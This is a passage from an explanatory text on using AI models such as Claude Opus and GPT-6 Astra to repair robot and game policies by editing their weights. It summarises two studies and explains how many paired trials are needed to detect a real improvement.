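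*Distilling Instructions into Weights* describes seven sessions with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Each session tried to repair one failing task, without access to the other sessions' work. It could try at most two edits within 96 practice episodes, then had to submit one or leave the policy unchanged. The researchers scored every submission on 64 new trials, running the edited and unedited policies from the same starting conditions.

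Only one submission passed. The robot had been told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, and it kept letting go of the cube too early. The edit raised its successes from 11 to 27 out of 64, fixing 22 trials that had failed and breaking 6 that had succeeded. These two counts are more informative than the net gain of 16 because they show how many outcomes the edit changed. If the edit made no real difference, each of the 28 changed trials would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would happen only about 0.4% of the time. Two other edits produced gains small enough to be due to chance, and four sessions submitted the unedited policy.

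The stacking task shows that editing can correct a decision without supplying a missing skill. The robot often closed its gripper on empty air above a stack of two cubes. In a second round with more time, the editor made a change that reduced these closures from 73 to 5 in the practice episodes. Successes on the new trials rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, a difference well within chance, as 17 failures became successes and 13 successes became failures. The robot still couldn't place the third cube accurately.

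Based on these results, *Distilling Instructions into Weights* recommends editing a policy if some input already makes it do the right thing, and training it otherwise. The robot could handle the cube when the instruction was worded more clearly, and another Claude Opus session used that wording to build an edit that raised the robot's successes from 27 to 106 out of 128. For a decision tree, the corresponding check is whether some branch already plays as intended. The Pong program had branches that lined the paddle up with the ball, but the tree that got past lava by following the wall had no branch for finding a goal that had moved.

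Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit robot policies and withdraw any edit that failed its own checks. The clearest fault was that a robot that could turn on a stove picked up a plate when the instruction was worded as "activate the cooking appliances heat source". In three separate sessions, GPT-6 Astra moved the network's representations of unfamiliar words towards those of familiar ones such as "stove", and all three edits helped. The best raised success on 765 held-out instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%, fixing 48 failures and causing four new ones.

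The other 13 sessions covered a second policy and other benchmarks. The editor withdrew its final edit in 12 of them, and the one edit it kept produced no significant gain. Zhang and colleagues report all 16 sessions and note that two withdrawn edits had shown small improvements. Publishing only the three successes would have made editing look far more reliable than it was.

Zhang and colleagues' controls would also suit repairs to readable policies. When they moved the same word representations by the same distances in random directions, success fell slightly, to 85.2%, so the benefit came from the content of the edit and not from disturbing the network. A designer could run a similar control in Pong by replacing the opponent's height with an irrelevant quantity. They also separated the 335 instructions that contained an edited word from the 430 that didn't, and outcomes changed only in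 the first group. The same check is possible with a decision tree, where the first group would be the states that reach the edited line.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Even an unchanged policy can get different results when run twice. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, the unedited robot succeeded in 14 of 16 trials on one task, then in 8 of 16 when the researchers repeated them from the same starting conditions. About 30% of paired outcomes typically differed between runs. If d is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ and n is the number of pairs, the smallest change in success rate that a test will usually detect is roughly

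2.8 × √(d/n)

"Usually" means 80% of the time, at the conventional 5% significance threshold. When d is 0.3, a test with 64 pairs can detect a change of about 19 percentage points, and a test with 256 pairs can detect a change of about 10. For example, the best wording edit's gain of 5.7 points was clear on 765 trials, but an earlier check with 200 trials had found no significant improvement.

Results from a single set of random seeds can also be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues tested another of their successful edits on practice tasks, it fixed 14 trials and broke none with one seed, but fixed two and broke four with another.

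Atari tests are noisy for similar reasons. A quarter of the time, the standard set-up repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it chose, and each game begins with up to 30 idle steps. Starting both agents from the same seed removes some of this variation, but their games diverge once they make different moves. Running the original agent twice on the same variant takes minutes, and the gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how large a gain chance alone can produce.
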